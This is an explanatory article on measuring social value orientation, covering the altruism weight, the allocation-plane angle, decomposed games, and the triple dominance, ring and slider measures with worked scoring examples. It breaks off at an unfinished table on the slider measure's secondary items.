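# Measuring how much an agent values others' payoffs with social value orientation instruments

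## What it means to put a weight on someone else's payoff

Social value orientation (SVO) is social psychology's term for how someone weighs their own payoff against another's when dividing resources between them. Psychologists have measured it since the late 1960s, economists study much the same thing as "social preferences", and researchers now also give the tests to language models. In these short tests, a person makes a series of choices that allocate money or points to themselves and another person, usually an anonymous stranger. The researcher then converts the choices into an angle that represents how the person weighs the two payoffs.

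Suppose someone can take 100 and leave a stranger 50, or take 85 and leave the stranger 85. The second option costs the chooser 15 and gives the stranger 35 more. A person who cares only about their own money takes the first option, but a person who takes the second must value each unit the stranger gets at no less than 15/35, or about 0.43, of a unit of their own.

The usual way to write this down is a utility function with one free number in it:

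U = own payoff + α × other's payoff

The number α is the altruism weight. The 85/85 option beats the 100/50 option when 85 + 85α is greater than 100 + 50α, which is true when α is above about 0.43. Ackermann and Murphy (2019) use this function in *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* and interpret α as the most a person would pay to raise the other's payoff by one unit. Someone with an α of 0.43 would pay up to 43 cents to give another person a dollar. Someone with an α of zero would pay nothing, and someone with a negative α would pay to make the other person worse off. Self-interest is therefore one possible SVO among many. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) make this point in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, which introduced the slider measure, now a standard instrument.

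A single choice only bounds α, though offering more options narrows the range somewhat. In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) had 148 people choose one of four ways to divide money with an anonymous other, including the two options above. Of these people, 73.6% chose 85 for each person, 16.9% took 100 and left 50, 5.4% took 50 and left 100, and 4.1% took 85 and left 15.

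Those choices imply a range for α if we treat each participant as a linear chooser, an idealised agent that maximises own payoff + α × other's payoff without error. An agent that moves from 85/85 to 50/100 gives up 35 so that the other gains 15, which it would do only if α exceeds 35/15, about 2.33. An agent that moves from 100/50 to 85/15 gives up 15 to take 35 away from the other, which requires an α below −0.43. So if the participants were linear choosers, nearly three quarters of them had an α between 0.43 and 2.33. That range is wide enough to include both people who value a stranger's money at half their own and people who value it at double. The 85/85 option is also the only equal split of the four, so it would attract anyone with inequality aversion, a preference for small differences between the two payoffs, whatever they thought about the total.

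### The allocation plane and three notations

Each option is a pair of numbers, so it is also a point on a graph. The allocation plane has own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's payoff on the vertical axis. A linear chooser is indifferent between any two points where the loss in own payoff equals α times the other's gain, and such points lie on a straight line. At right angles to that line runs the direction in which the chooser's utility rises fastest, α units up for every unit across. Call the angle between this direction and the horizontal axis θ. As long as own payoff counts positively,

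tan θ = α

and the chooser picks whichever available point lies farthest in direction θ. Switching from 100/50 to 85/85 requires an α above 0.43, or a θ above about 23°.

The idea that several distinct motives drive choices in experimental games predates this geometric picture. MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, credit David Messick and Charles McClintock (1968) with the original vocabulary, in which each motive is a rule for choosing: maximise own payoff, joint payoff or relative payoff. Griesinger and Livingston (1973) described a chooser by a single parameter, motivational orientation, which represents the relative weights on own and other's outcomes, and showed that the earlier motives were particular values of it. The motives could then be treated as directions in one plane, with every intermediate direction also possible, rather than as separate kinds of thing.

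A third notation splits one unit of weight between the two people:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here w is the share of concern that goes to the other. Dividing by (1 − w) recovers the first function, so α = w/(1 − w) and w = α/(1 + α). The threshold of α = 0.43 corresponds to w ≈ 0.3.

The weight w, the weight α and the angle are easy to confuse. A "weight of 0.5" means equal concern for both people if it is a w, but half as much concern for the other person as for oneself if it is an α. These correspond to angles of 45° and about 27° on the circle. The angle is also not proportional to α, so halving it from 45° to 22.5° lowers α from 1 to 0.41, not to 0.5.

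Two of the notations also fail for some preferences. The tangent repeats every 180°, so α = 1 describes both a chooser at 45°, who wants both people to gain, and one at −135°, who wants both to lose. This is why the formula needs the condition about own payoff. Writing the utility as cos θ × own + sin θ × other removes the problem, because the angle fixes the sign of both weights. The share w fails for strongly competitive preferences. No w corresponds to α = −1, because weights of +1 and −1 cannot be rescaled to add up to one. Below α = −1, the conversion reverses the preference. For example, α = −2 means 1 × own − 2 × other, but it converts to w = 2, which gives −1 × own + 2 × other. The angle is therefore the safest notation for calculations when a sample may contain strongly competitive people.

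### The ideal types

The table gives verbal rules for the four directions that have names. These rules follow the definitions in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a catalogue entry for one of the older instruments. The entry uses "cooperative" where most of the later literature uses "prosocial".

| Type | What the chooser maximises | θ | α | w | Choice among the four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
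| Altruistic | other's payoff | 90° | no finite value | 1 | 50 / 100 |
| Prosocial | own + other's | 45° | 1 | 0.5 | 85 / 85 |
| Individualistic | own payoff | 0° | 0 | 0 | 100 / 50 |
| Competitive | own − other's | −45° | −1 | none | 85 / 15 |

The circle also includes orientations beyond these four. MacCoun and Polcz show a version with eight labels, including "martyr" for someone who values both the other's gain and their own loss, and "sadistic" at −90° for someone who cares only that the other loses.

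"Altruistic" is the label most likely to mislead. In ordinary speech, anyone who gives something up for a stranger has acted altruistically, so anyone with a positive α would qualify. But the altruistic type, at 90°, puts no weight on their own payoff and would give up everything they have to raise the other's payoff by a cent. A person with α = 0.3 would pay 30 cents to give a stranger a dollar, yet picks 100/50 from the four options and is labeled "individualistic". A sample can therefore contain almost no one labeled altruistic even if nearly everyone in it has a positive α.

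The term "prosocial" has a similar but milder problem. MacCoun and Polcz object that there are many ways to be prosocial, while the type at 45° follows one specific rule, equal weight on both outcomes. They prefer names that state the rule, but the type names are still in use.

These angles describe preferences, and they can differ from the SVO angle, which an instrument computes from a set of choices. A perfect altruist scores about 61° on the slider measure, not 90°, because its items cover only part of the plane. Researchers often treat the two angles as the same. For instance, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2022), in *Social value orientation and conditional cooperation*, interpret a slider score of 45° as equal weight on own and others' payoffs.

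### Why the partner has no move

Watching people cooperate is an imperfect way to measure their concern for others, because cooperation also depends on what they expect from their partner.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. In the version that MacCoun and Polcz use, two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the partner gets 0. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 4 and lowers the partner's by 8. A linear chooser therefore cooperates if α is above 0.5 and defects if it is below, whatever the partner does. A cooperative move in this particular game would be decent evidence about α.

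If the lone defector's payoff drops from 12 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting earns the agent 2 more and leaves the partner with 8 less, so the agent will cooperate if α is above 0.25. Against a partner who defects, defecting earns the agent 4 more and leaves the partner with 6 less, so cooperation requires an α above 0.67. Someone with α = 0.3 who expects the partner to cooperate will therefore cooperate, while someone with α = 0.6 who expects the partner to defect will defect. An observer who ranked the two by their moves would wrongly conclude that the first cares more about others.

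An agent who values a partner's payoff as much as their own may still not cooperate. Ackermann and Murphy consider a joint-gain maximiser, who picks the largest total payoff however it is divided, and who is certain that the partner will defect. This person also defects whenever two defectors together earn more than a defector and a cooperator do. They warn that it is often impossible to separate preferences from beliefs from the record of play alone.

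Aksoy and Weesie (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian analysis of outcome- and process-based social preferences and beliefs*, found a strong relationship between people's own weights and the weights they attributed to others. If generous people also expect others to be generous, their cooperation has two sources, and we can't tell from their moves alone how much each contributes.

Decomposed games solve this problem by removing the partner's move. The participant chooses between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person, as in the 100/50 choice. The other person's actions have no effect, so the participant has no behavior to predict or influence. Researchers who also want to measure beliefs can ask about them separately. *Value Orientations, Expectations and Voluntary Contributions in Public Goods* (Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram, 1996) did this early on, using independent paid measures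 of value orientation and beliefs.

An online experiment by Bilancini and colleagues suggests that a fixed weight on others' payoffs may not fully explain how much people give. The 250 participants played in groups of four. Each had 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. For each point contributed, the giver loses half a point overall and each of the other three gains half a point. Someone who maximizes their own payoff plus α times each other member's payoff should therefore contribute everything if α is above one third and nothing if it is below, whatever the others contribute. Yet contributions rose with the amount people expected from the rest of the group, even after controlling for SVO scores. Participants stated their expectations after contributing, so some may have adjusted them to match what they gave. But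 if expectations did affect contributions, they did so for a reason that a fixed α doesn't capture, such as a wish to match what others give.

### One constant weight

Using an angle to describe a person assumes that a single constant weight α describes their choices, although the formula doesn't state this assumption. α has to be the same for small and large amounts, whether the chooser is ahead or behind, and for every recipient. For the score to be informative about behaviour elsewhere, the weight also has to carry over from a choice on paper to a game with a live partner.

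Economists have long allowed the weight to depend on who has more. The model of Charness and Rabin (2002), in the reduced form that *Beliefs and information in dictator games* (2013) uses, puts one weight on the other person's payoff when the chooser is ahead and another when the chooser is behind. If the options are 100 for the chooser with 50 for a stranger, or 85 for each, the choice can reveal only the first weight, because neither option leaves the chooser with less than the stranger.

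The weight a person puts on someone else's payoff also depends on who the other person is. Ackermann and colleagues cite work from 1966 in which people showed very different orientations towards a friend, an unknown person and an antagonist. They define reciprocity as the difference between a person's SVO towards someone they know nothing about and their SVO once they have information about the other. Ackermann and Murphy measured people's preferences before and after a repeated public goods game and found that these had shifted somewhat in response to how the others had played.

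In the most direct test, Aksoy and Weesie estimated the weight α that each participant put on the other's outcome, both in dictator games, where one person decides the division, and in a prisoner's dilemma where the players moved in turn. The average α was positive in the dictator games but negative in every role of the dilemma, even for second players whose partner had just cooperated. It was lowest for second players whose partner had defected.

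The straight-line form is also open to question. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compares 476 utility functions on two-option dictator games with randomised payoffs. The best one has seven parameters, including separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt, and an exponent that makes large payoffs count more than proportionally. This is weaker evidence about choosers than the number of functions suggests, because the comparison concerns the function people use to predict someone else's choices, and the experiment between human players had 73 unpaid undergraduates dividing amounts from 1 to 5. Still, about 27% of them had an estimated negative weight on the other's payoff, and roughly 16% had one on their own. On average they valued their own payoffs about three times as much as the other's. In the simple formula that would be an α of about a third, or 18° on the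 circle, but the estimate comes from a model whose envy and guilt terms already account for part of the concern for the other.

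## Running decomposed games and the ring measure

Decomposed games get their name from a way of rewriting the prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version, two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the other player gets 0. The payoffs are the same if each player instead chooses between giving the other player 8 and keeping nothing, or keeping 4 and giving nothing. Two players who give get 8 each, and two who keep get 4 each. If one keeps and the other gives, the keeper gets 4 + 8 = 12 and the giver gets 0. Each option is now a pair of numbers that can be understood without knowing the partner's move.

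The usual reference for this technique is a 1967 paper by the psychologist Dean Pruitt. Keiffer and Deutsch explain in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (1967) that Pruitt doubted the ordinary payoff table resembles real life, because it attaches every payoff to a joint action, whereas people more often see value in what each person does individually.

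Only some prisoner's dilemmas can be split this way. If each payoff is the sum of what a player takes and what the partner gives, then the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection must have the same sum as the payoffs of the lone defector and the lone cooperator. Here 8 + 4 = 12 + 0, so the split works. If the lone defector gets 10 instead of 12, the sums are 12 and 10, and no split exists. This is why a linear chooser's move depends on the partner when the lone defector gets 10 but not when the lone defector gets 12.

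### Same trade-off, different choices

If a game can be split, it can be split in many ways, because adding a constant to the chooser's payoff from every option and subtracting it from the other player's leaves the game unchanged. Keiffer and Deutsch tested three splits of one game. If both players chose green, each won 10 cents, and if both chose red, each lost 10 cents. If only one chose red, that player won 20 cents and the other lost 20. The last column gives the average number of green choices in 30 rounds against a program that always chose green.

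| Version | Green: own, other | Red: own, other | Green choices out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +10 | +10, −20 | 5.7 |
| B | −10, +20 | 0, −10 | 8.5 |
| C | +10, 0 | +20, −30 | 26.2 |

In every version, choosing green costs the player 10 cents and gives the other player 30 cents more, so a linear chooser picks green whenever α is above one third. But people chose green almost five times as often in version C as in version A. With the ordinary payoff table, the average was 17.2. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that red looked greedy in version C because it gave the chooser 20 cents and took 30 from the other player, while green gave the chooser 10 cents and took nothing from the other player, but they say they had no data to support this explanation.

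Each average comes from only six people, who played repeatedly and saw the other player's moves, so the gap may be a different size in one-shot choices. But Pruitt had also found that two of his three splits raised cooperation compared with the payoff table and one lowered it. Anyone writing new items should therefore assume that plus and minus signs affect choices, even when the trade-off stays the same.

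### Separating the motives

In 1968, Messick and McClintock turned decomposed games into a way of measuring motives. According to *Instruments*, a guide to measures for social dilemma research, participants imagine that they will never meet the other person and get no feedback about that person's choices.

A choice can separate two motives only if they favour different options. In version A above, someone who maximises their own payoff and someone who maximises their lead over the other person both pick red, so a red choice doesn't show which motive the person had. Only a joint-gain maximiser picks green. A second choice, between 560 for oneself with 300 for the other and 500 with 100, would separate the first two motives. The first option has the higher own payoff and the higher total, but the second has the bigger lead, 400 against 260. Someone who chose red in version A and then 560/300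 is acting like an individualist, while red followed by 500/100 fits a competitor.

A single question with three options can show whether an agent prefers the largest total, the largest payoff for itself or the largest lead over the other player. For example, these options could be 500/500, 560/300 and 500/100, respectively, with the agent's own payoff listed first.

### The triple dominance measure

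The triple dominance measure has nine questions of this kind. Van Lange, Otten, De Bruin and Joireman published it in 1997, and *Instruments* calls it the most commonly used measure of SVO. Participants read that they have a random partner, the "Other", whom they don't know and will not knowingly meet. They also read that every point has value to whoever receives it and that there are no right or wrong answers. They then circle A, B or C for each item. The researcher counts the choices of each type and labels a participant with a type if at least six of the nine choices match it.

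The table gives the own/other points for all nine items in the *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, the published form of the test. The printed form varies the order of the options. The last two columns show the weights at which a linear chooser stops choosing the individualistic option.

| Item | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Prosocial if α is above | Competitive if α is below |
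|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480/480 | 540/280 | 480/80 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 500/500 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 520/520 | 580/320 | 520/120 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 490/490 | 560/300 | 500/100 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 500/500 | 560/300 | 490/90 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 500/500 | 570/300 | 500/100 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 510/510 | 560/300 | 510/110 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 500/500 | 550/300 | 500/100 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
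| 9 | 490/490 | 540/300 | 480/100 | 0.26 | −0.30 |

In item 1, a chooser who moves from 540/280 to 480/480 gives up 60 points and gives the other 200 more. This is worthwhile if 200α is greater than 60, or α is above 0.3. A chooser who moves from 540/280 to 480/80 also loses 60 points but takes 200 away from the other, which is worthwhile only if α is below −0.3.

The thresholds vary a little between items, but the six-choice rule removes the variation. A linear chooser with an α just under 0.30 picks the prosocial option in items 7 to 9 and the individualistic option in items 1 to 6, which gives exactly the six choices needed for the individualistic label. Just above 0.30, the chooser switches to the prosocial option in items 1, 2, 3 and 5, for a total of seven prosocial choices. The same happens on the other side at −0.30. For an error-free linear chooser, the test therefore shows only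 whether α is above 0.30, below −0.30 or in between. On the circle, the dividing lines are at about 17° and −17°.

The "prosocial" label covers both a person who would pay 31 cents to give a stranger a dollar and one who would pay ten dollars. The prosocial option gives the other person the most points in every item, so even a pure altruist picks it. It is also the only equal split, so it attracts inequality-averse people too. Counting the prosocial choices from zero to nine adds little detail, because a linear chooser's count changes only when α is between 0.24 and 0.37.

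An error-free linear chooser is also classified unless α is exactly 0.30 or −0.30. But when Murphy and colleagues gave the test to 56 people at a European university, 18% were unclassifiable in the first session, though only 3% were a week later. The unclassifiable participants must have made errors or had preferences that a single α doesn't describe.

The six-choice rule is also a fairly weak screen against careless answers. Someone who circles letters at random has about a 13% chance of getting one of the three labels. *Instruments* mentions a looser rule that calls a person "proself" if their individualistic and competitive choices add up to six. Under that rule, two of every three options count towards the same label, so a random responder has a 65% chance of being called proself. A researcher who wants two groups would do better to apply the original rule and then merge the individualists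 with the competitors.

The instructions also tell the participant that the Other is making the same kind of choices, and that these will earn the participant points. Someone who expects the Other to be stingy might be stingy in return, and their answers would then partly reflect beliefs about the Other, which decomposed games are supposed to exclude. A linear chooser would not be affected, because the points from the Other's choices are added to the total whatever the participant chooses. Researchers can avoid the problem by telling participants that the Other has no choices to make.

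### The ring measure

Wim Liebrand described the ring measure in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (1984), which examined how people with different social motives act in a group game. He and McClintock published a computerised version in 1988. The options in the ring measure are points on a circle in the allocation plane, and the result is an angle.

The procedure has six steps:

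1. Draw a circle around the point where both payoffs are zero, and mark 24 points on it, 15° apart. With a radius of $15, the point at angle *a* pays 15 × cos *a* to the chooser and 15 × sin *a* to the other person.
2. Pair each point with its neighbour, which gives 24 pairs. Every point appears in two of them.
3. Ask the participant to choose one option from each pair.
4. Add up the 24 chosen amounts for self, and separately the 24 chosen amounts for the other.
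5. Treat the two totals as a point in the plane and find its direction from the centre. This is the SVO angle.
6. Find the distance of that point from the centre, divide it by twice the radius, and discard the participant if the result is below 60%.

Dividing the totals by 24 gives the average allocation, and its distance from the centre is the vector length. The researcher can use totals or averages, as long as the maximum length is on the same scale.

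The sample item in UBC Sauder's catalogue offers $14.50 for the chooser and −$3.90 for the other, or $13.00 and −$7.00. These are the points at −15° and −30° on a circle with a radius of $15, except that −$7.00 should be −$7.50. Anyone building the test should calculate the payoffs from the formula in step 1 instead of copying them from examples.

In step 5, the ordinary inverse tangent would give 45° even when the correct angle is −135°. Spreadsheets and statistics programs have a two-argument version, usually called atan2, that gives the correct angle.

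### A linear chooser with α = 0.5

Someone with an α of 0.5 has a true direction of 26.6°. The table shows what five neighbouring options on the $15 circle are worth to them.

| Option | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Own + 0.5 × other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 15.00 | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| 15° | 14.49 | 3.88 | 16.43 |
| 30° | 12.99 | 7.50 | 16.74 |
| 45° | 10.61 | 10.61 | 15.91 |
| 60° | 7.50 | 12.99 | 14.00 |

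The option at 30° is worth the most to this person, so they choose it both times it appears. In the other pairs, they choose whichever option lies closer to their true direction. They never choose the option at 210°, directly opposite, because both of its neighbours are better. They choose each of the remaining 22 options once.

All 24 points add up to zero because opposite points cancel. The person's choices include each point once, except that the 30° point appears twice and the 210° point is missing. Removing the 210° point has the same effect as adding its opposite, the 30° point, so the total is twice the 30° point, or $25.98 for self and $15.00 for the other. The angle is exactly 30°, and the length is $30, twice the radius.

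The same argument applies to any error-free linear chooser, so such a person always scores the angle of the nearest option. The score of 30° corresponds to an α of 0.58, but it covers a range of true values:

| SVO angle on the ring | α at that angle | Range of true α with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| 15° | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.30 |
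| 60° | 1.73 | 1.30 to 2.41 |

Scores fall between these angles only when a person's choices don't fit any single α. If the person above mistakenly chooses the 15° option over the 30° option once, their score drops to 22.5°, even though the 15° option is only 31 cents worse in their own terms. A 7.5° difference between two people may therefore reflect a single choice between options that one of them valued almost equally.

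The resolution depends on the spacing of the options, which differs between published versions. Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, used 32 pairs on two circles with 16 points each, so the options lay 22.5° apart. In one pair, participants chose between $3.30 for self with $7.90 for the other, and $6.00 for each. On that circle, the option nearest to our α = 0.5 chooser is at 22.5° instead of 30°. van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden (1996), in *Social Ties in a Public Good Experiment*, also used 32 pairs, but placed the points closer together around the common orientations. One of their pairs, 397 cents for self with 304 for the other against 433 with 250, spans only 7.5°. The finer steps were useful because 80% of the scores they analysed from the first round lay between −20° and 20°. On the standard ring, a linear chooser in that range can score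 only −15°, 0° or 15°.

### What the consistency check catches

The vector length is meant to detect careless answering. On an evenly spaced ring with 24 pairs, random choices produce an average length of about 28% of the maximum, and only about 3% of random responders pass a 60% cut-off. Van Dijk and colleagues put the average for random answers at 50%, in which case many more random responders would pass. They dropped 15 people in the first round of their experiment for scoring below the 60% cut-off.

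The check catches some errors much better than others. The slip in the example moved the angle by 7.5° but left the length at 99% of its maximum. If the same person instead takes the 135° option over the 120° option, which leaves both people with less, the length drops by about 13 percentage points while the angle hardly changes. Four such errors are enough to get someone discarded. The length is therefore a good sign of whether a person paid attention, but a poor sign of whether the angle is accurate to within one step.

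Liebrand and colleagues used a different 60% cut-off, classifying a person if more than 60% of their choices matched the pattern of one orientation. This rule excluded 7 of 133 people. It is much easier to meet than a vector length of 60%, because someone who answers at random already matches any given pattern half the time. When errors fall evenly around the circle, a vector length of 60% requires about 80% of the choices to match, and a person who matches on 60% has a length of only about 20%. A report that mentions only a "60% consistency criterion" therefore leaves unclear which rule was used. For researchers who want a stricter screen, *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* proposes better ways to weed out inconsistent answers on both instruments.

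### What the extra choices buy

The ring measure covers every direction in the plane, including the hostile ones. In half of its 24 pairs, one option leaves both people with more, as the first option does in UBC Sauder's item. Only someone with a negative weight on one of the payoffs would turn that option down. These pairs can identify a person who would pay heavily to hurt a stranger, or who prefers to lose money. By contrast, the triple dominance measure gives the same "competitive" label to anyone with an α below −0.30, however extreme.

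For most participants, though, those twelve answers are obvious. The other twelve pairs present six trade-offs, each once with gains and once with losses. For example, in one pair the chooser can give up $1.50 so that the other gets $3.62 more, and in its mirror image the chooser can lose $1.50 more so that the other loses $3.62 less. A linear chooser answers both the same way. Someone who doesn't may be treating losses differently from gains. A researcher can detect this with the ring measure but not with the triple dominance measure, where every payoff is positive.

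Some researchers prefer to avoid losses because collecting money from participants is awkward. They can add a constant to every payoff, for instance by moving the centre of the circle to 50/50, but they have to subtract it before calculating the angle. Otherwise, almost everyone looks prosocial. With a radius of 50, our α = 0.5 chooser would score 44°, and a perfect individualist would score 43° instead of 0°.

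Time matters less than the number of questions suggests. Murphy and colleagues gave both the ring measure and the nine-item triple dominance measure on paper in a single session of under 15 minutes. They were more concerned that only 55% of participants gave internally consistent answers on the ring. On retest, the ring also put people back in the same category no more often than the triple dominance measure did. The ring's advantages are therefore the kinds of motives it can detect and the angle it gives as a result. The triple dominance measure can divide a large sample into rough groups with fewer questions, but the researcher has to remember that it draws the line between individualistic and prosocial at an α of 0.30. Liebrand and colleagues drew the ring's line at 22.5°, which is an α of 0.41, so a person with an α of 0.35 can answer both tests without error and be classed as prosocial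 on the triple dominance measure and individualistic on the ring.

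## Running and scoring the slider measure

Murphy and colleagues' slider measure produces an angle, as the ring measure does, but uses six questions instead of 24. Each question shows a line of payoff pairs, and the respondent picks the pair they like best. In one question, the respondent can keep any amount from 50 to 100, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. Nine optional questions distinguish people who want a large total from people who want an equal split.

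### The six primary items

The items are built from four points in the allocation plane, one for each named type: altruistic (50/100), prosocial (85/85), individualistic (100/50) and competitive (85/15). Apart from rounding, the points lie on a circle of radius 50 centered on 50/50. Each of the six lines joining two of these points is one item. The table also shows the answers of Ruth, an invented respondent.

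| Item | One end (own/other) | Other end | Points joined | Ruth's choice | Ideal point nearer to her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | prosocial, competitive | 85/85 | prosocial |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | competitive, individualistic | 100/50 | individualistic |
| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | altruistic, prosocial | 85/85 | prosocial |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | altruistic, competitive | 63/68 | altruistic |
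| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | individualistic, altruistic | 81/69 | individualistic |
| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | individualistic, prosocial | 89/76 | prosocial |

The paper form prints nine options per item, consisting of the two ends and seven pairs between them. Dividing the line between the ends into eight equal steps and rounding to whole numbers, with halves going up, reproduces these options. Item 6 then runs 100/50, 98/54, 96/59 and so on to 85/85.

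In items 1 and 2, the respondent gives up nothing by helping the other person. In item 1 the respondent gets 85 whatever they choose. In item 2 both payoffs rise together, so anyone who chooses less than 100/50 gives up some of their own payoff to keep the other person's down. Only these two items can distinguish a competitor from an individualist. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) lists the options each motive favours, and in items 3 to 6 the competitor and the individualist prefer the same end of the line.

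### From six choices to an angle

The scoring rule uses the average payoffs over the six primary items:

SVO angle = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

For Ruth, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Her own payoffs are 85 + 100 + 85 + 63 + 81 + 89 = 503, an average of 83.83.
2. The other person's payoffs are 85 + 50 + 85 + 68 + 69 + 76 = 433, an average of 72.17.
3. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 33.83 and 22.17.
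4. The ratio 22.17/33.83 is 0.655, and its inverse tangent is 33.2°.

As with a ring centred on 50/50, 50 must be subtracted before calculating the angle. It must be subtracted from the average payoffs, because subtracting it from the totals would give Ruth 40.2°. Most software returns the inverse tangent in radians, so the result must be multiplied by 180/π to get degrees. The ordinary inverse tangent works here, unlike on the ring, because the average own payoff can't fall below 67.5.

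### The ideal types and the category boundaries

Murphy and colleagues calculated the angle for someone who follows one rule without error on all six items. The vector lengths in the last column are calculated from the same averages as the angles.

| Consistent type | Mean own / mean other | SVO angle | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 70.0 / 86.7 | 61.39° | 41.8 |
| Joint-gain maximiser | 84.2 / 75.8 to 75.8 / 84.2 | 37.09° to 52.91° | 42.4 to 42.8 |
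| Inequality minimiser | 82.2 / 74.7 | 37.48° | 40.5 |
| Individualist | 92.5 / 55.8 to 92.5 / 44.2 | 7.82° to −7.82° | 42.5 to 42.9 |
| Competitor | 90.0 / 38.3 | −16.26° | 41.7 |

Two of the types have a range of possible scores because each is indifferent between the options in a different item. Every option in item 5 adds up to 150, so a joint-gain maximiser can choose any of them. An individualist can choose any option in item 1, where their own payoff is always 85. In practice, self-interested people tend to be generous when it doesn't reduce their own payoff. The most common score in the original sample was 7.82°, which an individualist gets by choosing 85/85 in item 1.

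The altruist and the competitor fall short of 90° and −45° because each ideal point appears in only three of the six items. In the other three, the altruist's best available options are 85/85 twice and 100/50 once, which pulls the average to the right. The competitor's ideal point is likewise missing from items 3, 5 and 6, where the best available options are 85/85, 100/50 and 100/50.

The category boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring types:

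- Altruistic and prosocial: (61.39 + 52.91)/2 = 57.15°
- Prosocial and individualistic: (37.09 + 7.82)/2 = 22.45°
- Individualistic and competitive: (−7.82 − 16.26)/2 = −12.04°

Ruth is therefore prosocial. The boundaries depend entirely on which six lines the instrument uses, so they don't transfer to the ring. The 22.45° boundary also doesn't mark a change in people's motives. Murphy and colleagues include the categories for comparison with older research but recommend using the angle itself.

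### Ranking the motives and checking for contradictions

Each item joins two ideal points, so the answer also indicates which of the two the agent prefers. The six items cover every pairing of the four points, so the answers can produce a full ranking, but they can also contradict each other.

Murphy and colleagues provide a script for this check. A simple version can be done by hand by counting each item as a win for whichever of its two ideal points is nearer to the chosen option. With no ties, a set of answers is transitive exactly when the four ideal points have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. Ruth's answers are transitive, with three wins for prosocial, two for individualistic, one for altruistic and none for competitive.

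If Ruth had picked 59/96 in item 3, she would prefer the altruistic point to the prosocial one, the prosocial to the individualistic, and the individualistic to the altruistic. These preferences form a cycle, and these three points would have two wins each.

In the original sample, 98% of people gave transitive answers. The most common ranking, given by 27%, was the same as Ruth's, and another 25% put altruistic second and individualistic third. A further 25% tied individualistic and prosocial for first place. The ranking can also show what people like least, which can't be read directly from the angle. In this sample, 54% put competitive last and 46% put altruistic last.

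Passing this check is only modest evidence of careful answering. Someone who chose between the two ends of each line by coin toss would pass 37.5% of the time, because 24 of the 64 possible patterns of winners are consistent rankings.

### Vector length

A second check is the vector length, as on the ring but with the centre at 50/50:

vector length = √((mean to self − 50)² + (mean to other − 50)²)

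For Ruth, the length is √(33.83² + 22.17²), or 40.4. The ideal types all have lengths between about 40 and 43. Lengths are shorter when a person's choices reflect different orientations, or when they keep choosing the middle of the line.

In *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, Dieko Bakker and Jacob Dijkstra proposed excluding people whose vector is too short, and used a cut-off of 37.5. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) later used a more lenient cut-off of 35 in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*. They calculated it by subtracting two standard deviations (2.47 each) from the average length in their Dutch sample, 39.99.

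The cut-off of 35 was calculated from one sample's answers, so it has no special theoretical significance. Repeating the calculation on a sample with more careless people would give a lower average and a wider spread, which would make the cut-off more lenient when it should be strict. It is better to fix the number in advance.

The cut-off greatly affects how many people remain. de Matos Fernandes and colleagues found that 7% of responses had a length below 35, 12.5% below 37.5 and 36.4% below 40. A cut-off of 40 is hard to defend because a perfect inequality minimiser has a length of only 40.5, so a small slip could exclude them.

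The two checks mostly exclude different people. In the same data, 9% of responses were intransitive and 7% were too short, but together the checks removed about 14%, so about 2% failed both. Ruth's answers with 59/96 in item 3 are intransitive, but their length would be 38.0, which passes either of the lower cut-offs. Someone who chose the middle option in every item would express no contradictory preferences but would fail the length check, with a length of 32.9.

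That middle-of-the-line respondent would score 22.9°, just inside the prosocial range, which starts at 22.45°. People who answer at random average about the same angle, so their scores fall on both sides of the boundary. Bakker and Dijkstra likewise report that random answers mostly come out as cooperative or individualistic. Careless answers are hard to spot from the angles alone because they look like an ordinary mixture of the two most common types. By a rough calculation, about 30% of people who choose among the nine options at random would have a vector longer than 35, and fewer than 10% would have one longer than 37.5. This is a reason to prefer a cutoff of 37.5, or to use the length and transitivity checks together.

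### The nine secondary items

A joint-gain maximiser can score 37.09° on the primary items and an inequality minimiser scores 37.48°, so the angle alone can't be used to distinguish them. The secondary items are meant to separate the two. They join three points where the other person gets 100 (50/100, 70/100 and 90/100) to three where the respondent gets 100 (100/50, 100/70 and 100/90). Each of the nine lines crosses the diagonal where both people get the same amount. Someone who wants equality will choose a point at or near the crossing, while someone who wants the largest total will choose one end.

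Here are Ruth's answers. A step is the distance from one of the nine options to the next.

| Item | Line | Most equal option | Largest total | Ruth's choice | Steps from most equal | Steps from largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
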